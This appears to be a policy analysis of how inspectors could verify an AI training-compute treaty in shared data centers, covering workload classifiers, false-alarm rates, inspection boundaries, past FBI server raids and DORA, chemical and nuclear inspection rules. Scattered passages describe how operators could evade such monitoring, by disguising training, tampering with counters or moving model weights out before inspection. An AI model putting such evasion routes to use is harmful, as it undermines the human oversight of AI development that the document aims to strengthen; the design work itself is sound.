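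The classifier was 98.2% accurate on 30-second windows of readings. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the window to five seconds made almost no difference. When trained on eight chip models and tested on the ninth, the classifier was at least 99.4% accurate on ordinary workloads. Training on a variety of chips was important, because a classifier trained on a single consumer chip model often did worse than chance on data center hardware.

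Gargiulo and Kulp placed their probe on the power cables of a single H200 and collected 930 five-second recordings. They recorded 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, running inference and three kinds of training, with ten recordings of each task per model. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers and multiplying matrices.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted workloads into training, inference and non-AI work. It was 97% accurate on models it had not seen, while always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The clearest sign of training was the weight update. The chip's power draw becomes briefly quieter during the update because the chip is waiting for its memory. A probe needs to catch only one of these quiet moments, and Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. Larger jobs may go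 longer than five seconds between updates and would then need longer recordings.

The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the tests used different workloads and different sets of answers. Together they are good evidence that training leaves a recognizable trace in both slow counters and fast power measurements. In both studies, accuracy fell when the operator disguised training.

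### Missing from both experiments

Neither team tested a production cluster with many tenants. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training jobs, which run across thousands of machines, to be easier to recognize because the chips must exchange data regularly. Their multi-chip results are consistent with this, but nobody has yet confirmed it at the scale of Cluster A.

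The gap for Cluster B is more worrying. With 30,000 chips, it would fail almost any size check, so workload classification would have to clear it. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test model services with many simultaneous users. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference runs processed prompts but generated no text, and generating text takes up much of a chat service's time. If a classifier mistook Cluster B for a training job, inspectors would visit the machines that handle requests from 200,000 accounts.

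Both experiments used only Nvidia chips. A US-China agreement would also have to cover Huawei's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which have different counters and power patterns. The largest model either team trained had 70 billion weights, far fewer than today's frontier models.

Both teams also omit reinforcement learning from their lists of workloads. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts its weights to favor those that worked. Much of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which Dean and Larsen class as inference. The stage can also add a lot of capability. According to Radar Digital, three successive versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capability. Negotiators would have to decide whether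 generated attempts count toward a training limit. If they do, a classifier that correctly labels them as inference would still undercount training under the treaty.

### False alarms in Cluster C

An error rate of 3.06% sounds low, but Cluster C has 1,500 tenants. Suppose that none of them is training a model and that the classifier gives one verdict on each, with the same error rate as in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. The expected number of false alarms is

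1,500 × 0.0306 ≈ 46

Now suppose the provider first removes everyone with too few chips to approach 10²⁴ operations, and 12 tenants remain. The expected number falls to

12 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.4

If the errors are independent, there is about a 69% chance that none of the 12 tenants receives a false alarm. The size check also means that no one examines the other 1,488 tenants' chip readings, which matters because even slow telemetry can hint at what a tenant is running.

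The order of the two steps matters more when some tenants are training models. Many companies rent a few chips to adapt an existing model, which a treaty with a high threshold would not restrict. If 300 of the 1,500 tenants were doing this, a classifier applied to every tenant would flag about 297 of them correctly and 37 others wrongly. The inspectorate would have more than 330 flagged tenants, none of whom had broken a limit.

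It would also do poorly at singling out a real violator. With one violator among the 1,500 tenants and nobody else training, only about one flag in 47 would point to the right tenant. With the same violator among the 12 large tenants, about three flags in four would be correct. That second rate is a reasonable basis for a closer look, although inspectors cannot tell from telemetry alone which model a tenant trained or on what data.

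These calculations treat the published error rate as a rate per tenant, but Rahman and Tajdari measured it per 30-second window. The difference could help or hurt tenants, depending on how the errors arise. If errors were random and one suspicious window were enough to flag a tenant, about 98% of innocent tenants would be flagged within an hour. Almost none would be flagged if most of the hour's windows had to look like training.

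Errors are unlikely to be completely random, however. A simulation that resembles training will probably look like training all day, so longer observation will not clear it. In the extreme case, the same 46 tenants would trigger the alarm every time. They could easily give an innocent explanation, but they would have to tell somebody what they were running. The workloads in Cluster C also differ from those in the experiments, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 3.06%. A provider could measure it in a trial with tenants who agreed to declare their jobs, before any inspectorate relied on the result.

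### Who runs the test

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to flag clusters. It already holds the bills and can read the counters, so the inspectorate would learn only which tenants the provider had flagged. Heim and colleagues compare this role to that of banks and airlines, which keep records and check identities to meet legal requirements. The provider can also trust its readings when the suspect is a tenant, because tenants control their own software but not the underlying machine.

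The weakness is that the provider may be the suspect. It controls both the hardware and the software that reports the readings, and in Cluster B it would be judging its own model service. Even an honest provider has reasons to be lenient. The classifier produces a probability of training, and somebody has to choose how high that must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a provider to set the threshold high to avoid flagging legitimate customers, and a regulator to set it low and accept more false alarms. If an agreement left the choice to whoever ran the software, the same readings could produce very different lists depending on who that was.

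If the inspectorate ran the test, it could choose the level itself and repeat the analysis when it had doubts. But it would also hold raw telemetry on every tenant it tested, from which it might infer working hours or the family of model in use. A dishonest provider could still alter the counter readings before handing over copies. An external probe like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used avoids this, but inspectors would need physical access and probably a continuous presence at the site.

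Putting probes on all 100,000 chips on the campus would be a huge undertaking. Inspectors could instead measure ten randomly chosen chips for each of the 12 tenants remaining in Cluster C after a size check, or 120 chips in total. They would still depend on the provider for a reliable record of which chips each tenant was using at the time.

Dean and Larsen's plan relies on detailed logs instead of telemetry. AI companies would record each workload's chip-hours, user or API key, model and data, and a third-party auditor would check the published totals. The logs would include transcripts of many conversations, except where the company had agreed with the customer not to retain them. Dean and Larsen argue that additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditor. Such logs could show what a job was for, which a power reading cannot. But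 an auditor who checked Cluster B this way would handle identifiers and some conversations from its 200,000 accounts.

A sealed device would reveal the least to outsiders. Both sides would examine it before installation. It would then read the counters or a probe, run the classifier inside the data center and release only a verdict for each job. The provider could label jobs with random numbers and match a number to a tenant's name only after an alarm. Neither the inspectorate nor its home government would then receive the readings of tenants who passed.

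Rahman and Tajdari specify three protections that such a device would need. It must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot tamper with. It must sign the readings so that nobody can substitute forgeries or replay old readings. It must also verify its own software at startup, or someone could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. They assumed these protections in their analysis and left building them to hardware engineers. Gargiulo and Kulp likewise say that an auditor's probe would need protection against tampering.

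Even a well-built device would need regular updates for new chips and kinds of workload. Each update could let one side add a hidden channel for tenants' readings or let the other weaken the test, so both would have to reinspect the software each time.

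## Confining an inspection to the flagged cluster

A flagged cluster usually shares storage, cables and software with other tenants' machines, and through any of these an inspection of one tenant can extend to others. No AI inspections are on record, so the closest evidence comes from three US criminal investigations. In each, federal agents went to a data center for one suspect's servers and cut off customers who had nothing to do with the case.

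### Three raids on shared servers

On April 2, 2009, FBI agents raided a Dallas data center where Core IP Networks housed other companies' servers. They were investigating an alleged fraud against AT&T and Verizon, and their warrant listed a single cabinet, according to *When the FBI Raids a Data Center* (Lemos, 2009). But *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reported that they appeared to have taken every server in the facility, which held equipment from about 50 businesses. Three weeks earlier, the FBI had raided another provider, Crydon, whose owner counted more than 300 customers, according to Data Center Knowledge.

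The agents took all the servers and backup tapes of Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers. These included duplicate servers kept in case of an outage. The company sued the same day. Zetter (2009) reported in *Company Caught in Texas Data Center Raid Loses Suit Against FBI* that a federal court refused to order the equipment's return after hearing privately from the agent who led the raid. The agent said that Liquid Motors was not under investigation, but that other people might have used its equipment for fraud. The FBI did offer to copy the company's data onto blank tapes.

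James Aquilina, a former federal prosecutor, told Lemos that judges and agents usually work with a data center to narrow a search. That was difficult in Dallas, where the provider was itself a suspect. Inspectors checking a provider's own AI model would have the same difficulty, because they couldn't take the provider's word for which equipment was suspect.

The second raid, on June 21, 2011, hit DigitalOne, a Swiss company that rented out blade servers, thin computers that slide into a shared enclosure. Its chief executive said the FBI wanted one client's servers but also took dozens of unrelated ones. At least 120 companies' websites were still down 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). The chief executive later lowered his count to 16 servers in a single enclosure, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated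 an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011). The FBI did not immediately comment, Kopytoff (2011) reported in *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*.

The bookmarking site Pinboard lost its main database server for about a day in an FBI raid. The site went offline for several hours and ran with reduced features for about four days, but a backup server held an up-to-date copy of everything. The server the FBI took also contained the full database and the site's source code, according to Pinboard's *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). Instapaper, a service for saving articles, lost a server in the same raid but kept its data because the server's drives were in a separate enclosure that the agents left behind.

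In the Megaupload case, customers lost their files even though the agents left the servers in place. Megaupload was a file-storage service that leased 1,103 servers from Carpathia Hosting. After shutting it down on January 19, 2012, agents spent about a week copying selected data and then left, according to the U.S. government's *Response of the United States to Non-Party Kyle Goodwin’s Motion* (2012). Copying every server would have taken an estimated 22,000 person-hours. Carpathia did not reconnect the machines. Its lawyer told the court that the company was "not free to turn the servers back on", according to a filing by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

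Kyle Goodwin, a Megaupload customer, filmed high school sports in Ohio. His own backup drive had failed around the time of the raid, and he spent years asking for his files. In April 2012 the court told all sides to work out a plan for the data, EFF reported, but the talks failed. The government argued that it had no duty to warn users or pay for their losses, and that Goodwin was free to hire an expert to retrieve his files. Five years later the trial court had still not ruled on his request, according to *Petition for Writ of Mandamus on Behalf of Kyle Goodwin* (Davis, Stoltz and colleagues, 2017). An appeals court then declined to intervene, saying the record did not show that the trial court had refused to decide (order quoted in TorrentFreak's *Appeals Court Won’t Help Megaupload User to Get His Files Back*).

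The government also pointed out that, of Megaupload's millions of users, only Goodwin had come forward. But in a case brought by the US consumer protection agency, the FTC (2009), more than 20 outsiders asked for content they had lost when a court order disrupted a company's servers, and the judge suspected that language barriers and practical obstacles had kept other affected people from complaining. A small tenant in Cluster C might not complain either, because it might not know that an inspection had stopped its job.

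These were seizures, which have a different purpose from inspections. Agents building a criminal case take or copy whatever might be evidence and may keep it until the case ends. Treaty inspectors would have a narrower question, such as whether a job had exceeded a limit, and could often answer it while the machines kept running. Long outages should therefore be rarer. Exposure of customers' data could be worse, however, because the inspectors may work for a rival state. Megaupload's customers lost service mainly because nobody took responsibility for restarting the servers. The same could happen after an inspection, so an agreement should specify who reconnects the machines and by what date.

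### What a cluster shares with its neighbors

Scott Gode of the service provider Azaleos told Lemos that even a customer with its own machine depends on shared storage systems and caching devices. An AI cluster may share much more. The table lists the main shared parts and ways to separate them.

| Shared part | How it could lead inspectors to other tenants | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | One disk may hold pieces of many tenants' files, and a copy of the disk contains all of them | A storage system for each large cluster, or a different encryption key for each tenant |
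| Network fabric (the switches and cables that link machines) | A tap on a shared switch also picks up the neighbors' traffic | Separate switches, with taps only on cables inside the flagged cluster |
| Job scheduler | One queue lists every tenant's jobs | A separate scheduler and queue for each cluster |
| Management software | One administrator's login may open thousands of machines | Accounts that work only inside the flagged cluster |
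| Logs | One database collects records from the whole site | A separate log store for each cluster |
| Backups | Old copies may mix tenants and sit in another building or country | Separate backup sets, each with its own key |
| Staff | Engineers know about several tenants and may mention them in an interview | A team that works only on the flagged cluster |
| Building | Inspectors pass other tenants' racks, and one power meter may cover several halls | A separate hall with its own entrance and meters |

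The provider has to separate logs before anyone asks for them. If it waits until a visit and then deletes other tenants' entries from a shared log, inspectors can't tell whether it also deleted evidence, and they would have good reason to demand the original. With separate logs, the provider can hand over a complete record that contains no other tenants' entries.

Separating the network also helps inspectors confirm that they have seen the whole job. If fast cables run from Cluster A to Cluster C, part of a suspect training job could be running on Cluster C's chips, and inspectors would want to look there. Dividing the traffic in software keeps tenants from reading each other's data, but an operator can quietly change the settings, so disconnected cables are easier for inspectors to check.

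Separate storage, switches and logging cost money because each cluster needs its own spare capacity and there is more equipment to maintain. The separation also tends to weaken as engineers connect systems for convenience. A provider can test for this before a visit by searching the flagged cluster's logs for other tenants' account numbers, or by trying the cluster's administrator logins on neighboring machines. If any of those account numbers appear or any of the logins work, the cluster is not fully separated.

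### Sites with one tenant

An inspection takes the least work to confine when a hall or site has only one tenant, as several of the largest AI sites already do. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits. The table shows Epoch AI's top five by computing power, with the users listed in a mid-2026 Epoch AI dataset.

| Site | Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Owner | Users |
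|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus | 770,000 | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

Three of the five have a single user, and two of those belong to a company that provides them to an AI developer. Developers are also signing much larger leases. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease runs for 20 years, according to *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* (Kanchwala). Ten gigawatts is about half the combined power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Anthropic has signed $530 billion of data center leases,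 according to *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* (Vaughan).

A site with several users may still have clear internal boundaries. Epoch AI counts buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are within 10 kilometers of each other, so the three companies at Colossus 2 could be in different halls. But tenants can change, so an inspectorate would need a current floor plan before every visit. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

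Shared clusters will also remain common, since the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated in May. Even a site with one tenant may handle data from millions of people if the tenant runs a chat service there.

The main drawback of a dedicated hall is unused capacity. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A provider could earn more by renting idle chips to small customers, but those customers would become bystanders inside the flagged cluster. A second tenant's job in the hall's queue would be an early sign of this.

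### Moving tenants or freezing the site

If tenants already share machines, the provider can move the uninvolved tenants out before inspectors arrive or leave everything in place. Moving them protects their content and lets them keep working, if other machines are free and the new site is outside the inspection. Pinboard kept running because it had a copy on a second server, but Liquid Motors lost its duplicates along with its main servers.

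A violator could also move evidence out. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in about 11 seconds. Moving ordinary customers' data may take far longer. Megaupload's users had stored about 25 petabytes on the Carpathia servers, which would take 23 days to transfer over the same link. If an inspectorate gave bystanders enough notice to leave, a violator would have far more time than it needed to remove the weights.

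Freezing everything avoids this problem but stops innocent tenants' work. If Cluster C's 20,000 chips rented for $2 an hour each, a full freeze would cost $960,000 a day in lost rent alone. Switching the machines off would also erase the chips' working memory, which may hold the evidence inspectors came for. To preserve it, inspectors would have to pause jobs with the power on or save the memory to disk before the shutdown.

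Long freezes also cost money and put the data at risk. By 2015 QTS, which had bought Carpathia, was paying $5,760 a month to store the Megaupload servers and wanted permission to wipe them, according to TorrentFreak's *Hosting Company Wants to Wipe 1,103 Megaupload Servers*. Another host had already wiped hundreds. QTS warned the court that the idle drives would probably fail at a high rate. Megaupload argued that the government had to preserve the rest of the data because it had copied only selected parts, TorrentFreak's *Megaupload Hard Drives Are Unreadable, Hosting Company Warns* reported. A developer accused of breaking a treaty could make the same argument about its own records. A freeze therefore needs an end date, a budget and regular checks that the drives still work.

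A narrower freeze would cover records instead of machines. The provider would stop deleting logs and old backups as soon as the inspectorate flagged a cluster, while tenants kept running their jobs. This would be a small burden, but it would not stop a tenant from deleting its own files.

If bystanders do move, the inspectorate needs a sealed log of everything that crosses the boundary. For each movement, the provider would record the time, the source and destination, the amount of data, and a random number in place of the tenant's name. The provider would immediately send the inspectorate a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint of the record that doesn't reveal its contents. If a movement later looked suspicious, the inspectorate could ask for the record and check it against the fingerprint, which would not match if the record had been changed.

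A commitment can't expose a data transfer that the provider never recorded, so the inspectorate also needs its own meter on the cables that cross the boundary. The meter would count bytes without reading them. If it counted 900 terabytes leaving and the log listed only 700, the provider would have to explain the other 200.

Even with a complete log, inspectors would not see a 140-gigabyte model hidden in a large customer transfer. As a further safeguard, customers could take copies of their data but leave the original disks on site, encrypted and sealed, until the inspection ends. A hospital could then resume work elsewhere within hours, and inspectors could ask to have a disk checked if the transfer from it looked suspicious. The provider would have to pay for twice the storage, and data from uninvolved customers would stay in the building a little longer.

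### The boundary on the invented campus

Cluster A is easy to isolate because one developer leases all 50,000 chips and no other customer has to be moved. The provider can give the cluster its own hall, storage, scheduler and log store when the lease begins, then disconnect it from the other clusters before a visit. Housing the ordinary servers in a separate building, as Scher and colleagues encourage, would keep inspectors away from the hospital group, the bank and the ministry.

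In Cluster C, the boundary must follow racks or individual machines. Suppose the inspectorate flags a tenant that rents 400 chips. If the scheduler has packed the tenant's jobs together, they fill 50 eight-chip servers. If it has placed one of the tenant's chips in each of 400 servers, those servers also contain 2,800 chips that other tenants may be using. DigitalOne's customers had a similar problem because an enclosure held several customers' servers.

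The provider could avoid this by reserving whole servers for every tenant large enough to reach the treaty limit. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, at most 57 tenants could reach it, because each would need about 322 chips and every other tenant has at least one. Rounding up to whole servers would leave at most seven chips idle per tenant, or 399 in all, about 2% of the cluster. Whole racks would be easier to inspect, because a rack often has its own network switch and power supply. With four servers to a rack, however, up to 31 chips could be idle per tenant, or 1,767 in all, almost 9% of the cluster. If the limit is 10²² operations, all 1,500 tenants might need their own servers, which could leave up to 10,500 chips idle, more than half the cluster.

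The boundary should also be limited by date. Servers pass from tenant to tenant, so inspectors should receive a server's logs only for the period when the flagged tenant rented it. The provider should wipe the server's local disk between tenants, after saving any records that the agreement requires.

Another option for Cluster C is to limit how fast data can enter or leave each small group of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be fast enough for the text of requests and answers but too slow for gradients, the weight corrections that chips must exchange during training. If each of the 128 chips wrote 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, the group would send roughly half a megabyte a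 second. Over a link twice that fast, sending one set of uncompressed gradients for a model with 70 billion weights would take about 39 hours.

Inspectors could then confirm the speed of the links without seeing any code and rule out an efficient training job spread across the whole cluster. At the rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, one group of 128 chips working alone would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations. It could still reach 10²⁴ in 226 days, so the method suits a high limit better than a low one. The method would also inconvenience tenants that load large datasets or legitimately train on more than 128 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across distant machines could make it unsafe to ignore small groups of chips.

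Confining an inspection to Cluster B would still include its customers, because their requests are the workload. If the provider redirected all 200,000 accounts to another site, inspectors would find idle chips and learn nothing about what the cluster had been doing. They could inspect only a random sample, such as 30 of the 3,750 servers, but each of those would still process requests from many accounts. Protecting bystanders in Cluster B would require a method of checking that hides their prompts and answers from the inspectors.

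## Rules for inspectors inside a shared data center

A boundary around the flagged cluster limits where inspectors can go. Inspectors also need rules on what they may ask for, how they may examine it and what they may take away. Officials already work under such rules at other sites that hold confidential information. EU financial supervisors can inspect the cloud providers that banks depend on, chemical weapons inspectors can enter factories that use confidential processes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits nuclear sites with confidential designs.

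### How EU supervisors inspect a cloud provider

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, puts finance's most important technology suppliers under direct supervision. In November 2025, the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), one each for banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 such suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). The Next Web (2026) also names Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, though officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026 expected AI developers to qualify in future.

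The ESAs' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025), a guide to this oversight, divides an inspection into stages. Each provider's lead overseer, one of the three authorities, assesses the provider's risks and draws up a plan every year. A team of the lead overseer's staff and national regulators then reviews the information the authorities already have, chooses the subject areas and identifies the questions that only a visit can answer.

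Next, the lead overseer issues a written decision. It states the subject and purpose of the inspection, the start date, the penalties for refusing, and the provider's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. A separate written authorization names the inspectors, who must show it before using their powers. The provider receives reasonable notice, except in an emergency or when a warning would defeat the inspection.

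The team can enter business premises, gather documents, and seal rooms or records for as long as the inspection requires. It then writes a report of the facts and its preliminary findings, which the provider checks. The two sides discuss the important findings at a closing meeting. The lead overseer adopts recommendations within three months after the inspection ends.

An AI treaty could copy most of this paperwork. Suppose inspectors are ordered to determine whether one tenant's job on 50 listed servers exceeded 10²⁴ operations between two dates. The provider then has grounds to refuse a request for any other tenant's files. It would lack those grounds if the order were only to verify compliance. Naming the inspectors also helps, because other tenants have more to fear from an engineer on loan from a competitor than from a career inspector.

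DORA's limit on subject matter would protect bystanders less well. DORA's oversight excludes problems with services for customers outside finance, but under Article 39, in the official text on EUR-Lex, an inspection covers all relevant systems, networks and data "used for, or contributing to" services for financial firms. On the invented campus, the inspection would cover a switch that carries the bank's traffic even if it also carried the hospital group's. An order for an AI inspection should therefore list equipment and dates instead of a category of customer.

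A more basic difference is that bank supervisors examine a provider's controls, while treaty inspectors would want to know what a particular tenant ran. Supervisors can often learn how a provider installs security updates or encrypts data from policies, test reports and interviews, without opening a customer's files. DORA's methods also suit some of the treaty inspectors' questions well, such as whether staff can delete a log entry without leaving a trace. But the methods don't include a way to check a training job while keeping its contents secret.

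### Objections on behalf of other customers

Suppose the supervisors decide that a storage system on the campus is unsafe for the bank and recommend replacing it. The hospital group uses the same system and would be offline for a weekend during the replacement. Before the recommendation becomes final, the provider has 30 calendar days to show how it would affect customers outside DORA and to suggest ways of reducing the harm. The supervisors may then adjust the recommendation. Once they adopt it, the provider has 60 days to accept it or explain its refusal. According to the regulation's preamble, printed beside the article in Springlex's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022), the opportunity to comment is a right of the provider, so the hospital group has to rely on the provider to speak for it.

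The 30 days apply to the remedy, which comes after the inspectors have already seen what they came to see. An earlier step in the ESAs' guide would help bystander tenants more. When a provider receives its annual oversight plan, it can submit a statement on the expected effects on nonfinancial customers. Treaty inspectors should hear similar objections before each visit, but the deadline should be hours, because Cluster A could finish a forbidden job many times over during a month-long comment period.

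Banks also have inspection rights. Under Article 30, a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The article, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), also lists "the right to agree on alternative assurance levels if other clients' rights are affected". A bank that shares storage with the hospital group might, for example, accept an independent auditor's test of the system instead of running its own.

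It is unclear how Article 30's right to unrestricted access fits with its right to agree on something less when other clients' rights are affected. In August 2023 someone asked EIOPA (2023), the EU's insurance authority, whether a contract needs the clause on alternatives only if it restricts access. EIOPA's website lists the question as rejected. Article 30 also contains no procedure for deciding whether another client's rights are affected, or for resolving disagreements over the alternative. An AI treaty would need both procedures, because a provider could otherwise try to block an inspection by claiming that every disk held another client's data.

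The European Central Bank does not let banks' internal auditors rely on certificates alone, but it encourages groups of banks to audit their cloud provider jointly, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025). One joint visit for 40 banks exposes the other tenants once instead of 40 times. Governments could likewise share AI inspections, with a single team and a single report. However, if a tenant's secret slipped into the report, it would reach every government that took part.

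### Inspections abroad

DORA inspectors have fewer powers outside the EU. They may visit a site there only if the lead overseer considers the visit necessary and it relates directly to services for EU financial firms. The provider must also consent, and the host country's regulator must not object. Inspectors may then enter the premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk, but they may not seal anything, summon the provider's representatives or demand records of telephone and data traffic. If they can't visit, they work from the evidence they have and take the missed visit into account in their recommendations.

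These limits matter because many of the largest cloud providers are American. The November 2025 list includes some EU subsidiaries, but *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

Under an AI treaty between rival powers, every inspection by the other side would take place abroad. If providers and host governments could veto each visit, they could protect violators as well as bystanders, so states would have to consent to inspections when they joined. The EU's approach to confidentiality is a better model. Before the European Supervisory Authorities sign a cooperation agreement with a foreign regulator, they check that its secrecy rules are equivalent to the EU's. EIOPA, one of these authorities, lists only British regulators as having passed, and Business Quarter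 reports that the agreement with them dates from January 2026. American and Chinese agencies would probably find it much harder to approve each other's rules.

Practical experience with DORA inspections is limited so far. In their work program, the ESAs (2025) planned the first full oversight cycle for 2026. Business Quarter's account of the December conference mentions the power to inspect but no completed inspection of a hyperscaler. The ESAs do not publish their recommendations, so an inspection could happen without the public knowing.

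### Covers and random choice in chemical inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The site may be a drug factory with valuable secret processes unrelated to weapons, and the host state can protect those secrets through managed access.

The convention's Verification Annex allows the host to remove papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers. The host can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether the convention's listed chemicals, or what they break down into, are present. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. It can also use random selective access, in which the host limits how many buildings the inspectors may enter and the inspectors choose which ones.

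The restriction on chemical analysis adapts best to AI data centers. A full analysis might reveal a company's recipe, so the restricted one shows only whether a listed chemical is present. An AI inspectorate could similarly accept an instrument that reports only whether a job exceeded the limit.

Covers are less useful in a data center because they can hide a rack label or a screen with customers' names, but not data on a shared network. An inspector with a login to the management system could see everything the covers hide without lifting them. Logging off the computers makes more sense in a chemical plant, where they are incidental, than in a data center, where they are what the inspectors came to check.

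Random selective access could work well for finding a large job that someone has hidden among small ones. Cluster C has 2,500 servers with eight chips each. A job that reaches 10²⁴ operations in 90 days needs about 320 chips, or 40 full servers. If inspectors choose 200 servers at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 40 is

1 − (2,300/2,500 × 2,299/2,499 × … × 2,261/2,461) ≈ 97%

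A random sample of 100 servers would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of the hidden job's 40. In a sample of 200, on average only about three would belong to the hidden job, and the other 197 would be running bystanders' work or nothing. Inspectors should therefore check only chip readings at this stage. Finding one of the 40 would also reveal a training job but not its size. Inspectors could instead sample only the servers of tenants large enough to reach the limit. That would spare small tenants but miss a job spread across many small accounts.

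The draw of servers to inspect is worthless if the operator can move jobs after seeing the result. A chemical plant can't move a reactor during an inspection, but a scheduler can move a job to another server in seconds. The provider would therefore have to send the inspectorate a commitment to its list of job assignments before the inspectors chose their servers.

The host of a challenge inspection has up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them into the site. Meanwhile, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving it, but that would not detect data leaving over a network. A 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry almost 5 petabytes out of a data center in that time. Monitoring these transfers would require a meter on the outgoing cables, installed before the provider received notice.

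A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. It might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. An AI treaty should copy this duty, because otherwise a provider could end any line of inquiry by calling the records confidential. If the provider won't show Cluster C's job queue because it names 1,500 tenants, it could show the flagged tenant's entries and give only chip counts for the others. The inspectors could then check that all the counts, including idle chips, added up to the cluster's 20,000 chips.

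Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host state has the power to restrict inspectors' access, and it may not care much about a foreign tenant's secrets. An AI treaty could let the provider invoke the same protections on its tenants' behalf. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so experience with the rules for them comes from exercises.

### Managed access at nuclear sites

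The IAEA's Model Additional Protocol of 1997 is a template for agreements that give the agency wider access to a country's nuclear sites and related locations. The agency must request a visit in writing, stating its reasons and planned activities. It normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site for another inspection.

Article 7 of the protocol lets a state ask for managed access to protect information that is commercially sensitive or could help someone build a weapon. Managed access must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. At some kinds of location, a state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

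A state can also tell the IAEA in its declarations where managed access may be necessary. Cloud providers would benefit from a similar rule. The provider on the hypothetical campus could list the operations room and the shared storage before anyone accused a tenant, and agree with the inspectorate on how to handle each. A secrecy claim filed long before an inspection is more believable than one first made when inspectors arrive.

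The physical methods transfer less well to data centers. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and test it for traces of nuclear material to learn what people have handled there without studying the equipment closely. A finished computation leaves no similar physical trace, and the logs are only as reliable as the people who keep them. Seals are also less useful, because a seal on a server rack doesn't prevent anyone from logging in remotely, whereas an intact seal on a container of uranium is good evidence that the uranium is still inside.

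Counting equipment is more promising. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools, including the physical inventory listing. This is an itemized report of the nuclear material at a facility, which the agency compares with data from its own visits. The AI version would list a data center's chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and the operator would submit it confidentially to a central authority. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists.

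An inventory of this kind would contain nothing about tenants. If it listed 2,500 servers in Cluster C and the inspectors counted 2,512, the provider would have to account for the 12 extra servers, containing 96 chips. Even a perfect count would not show how the chips had been used.

### A visit to the invented campus

Suppose the inspectorate flags a Cluster C tenant that rents 400 chips in 50 dedicated servers. At the rate assumed earlier, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and the inspectors want to know whether the tenant exceeded 10²⁴ operations. The rules below are an untested proposal that combines elements of the three regimes with the technical boundary around the flagged servers. The deadlines are illustrative.

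| Stage | Rule | Sign that someone has broken it |
|---|---|---|
| Long before any visit | The provider and the inspectorate agree on a list of shared rooms and systems and how to handle each | Inspectors find a shared system that is missing from the list |
| Order | The order states one question, the 50 servers, the 90 days and the inspectors' names | An unnamed person joins the team, or someone requests a record from outside the 90 days |
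| One hour after notice | The provider stops deleting the flagged tenant's records and sends commitments to its logs and job assignments | A record does not match its commitment |
| Twelve hours after notice | The provider reports likely effects on bystander tenants and offers an alternative for anything it withholds | The provider withholds something and offers no alternative |
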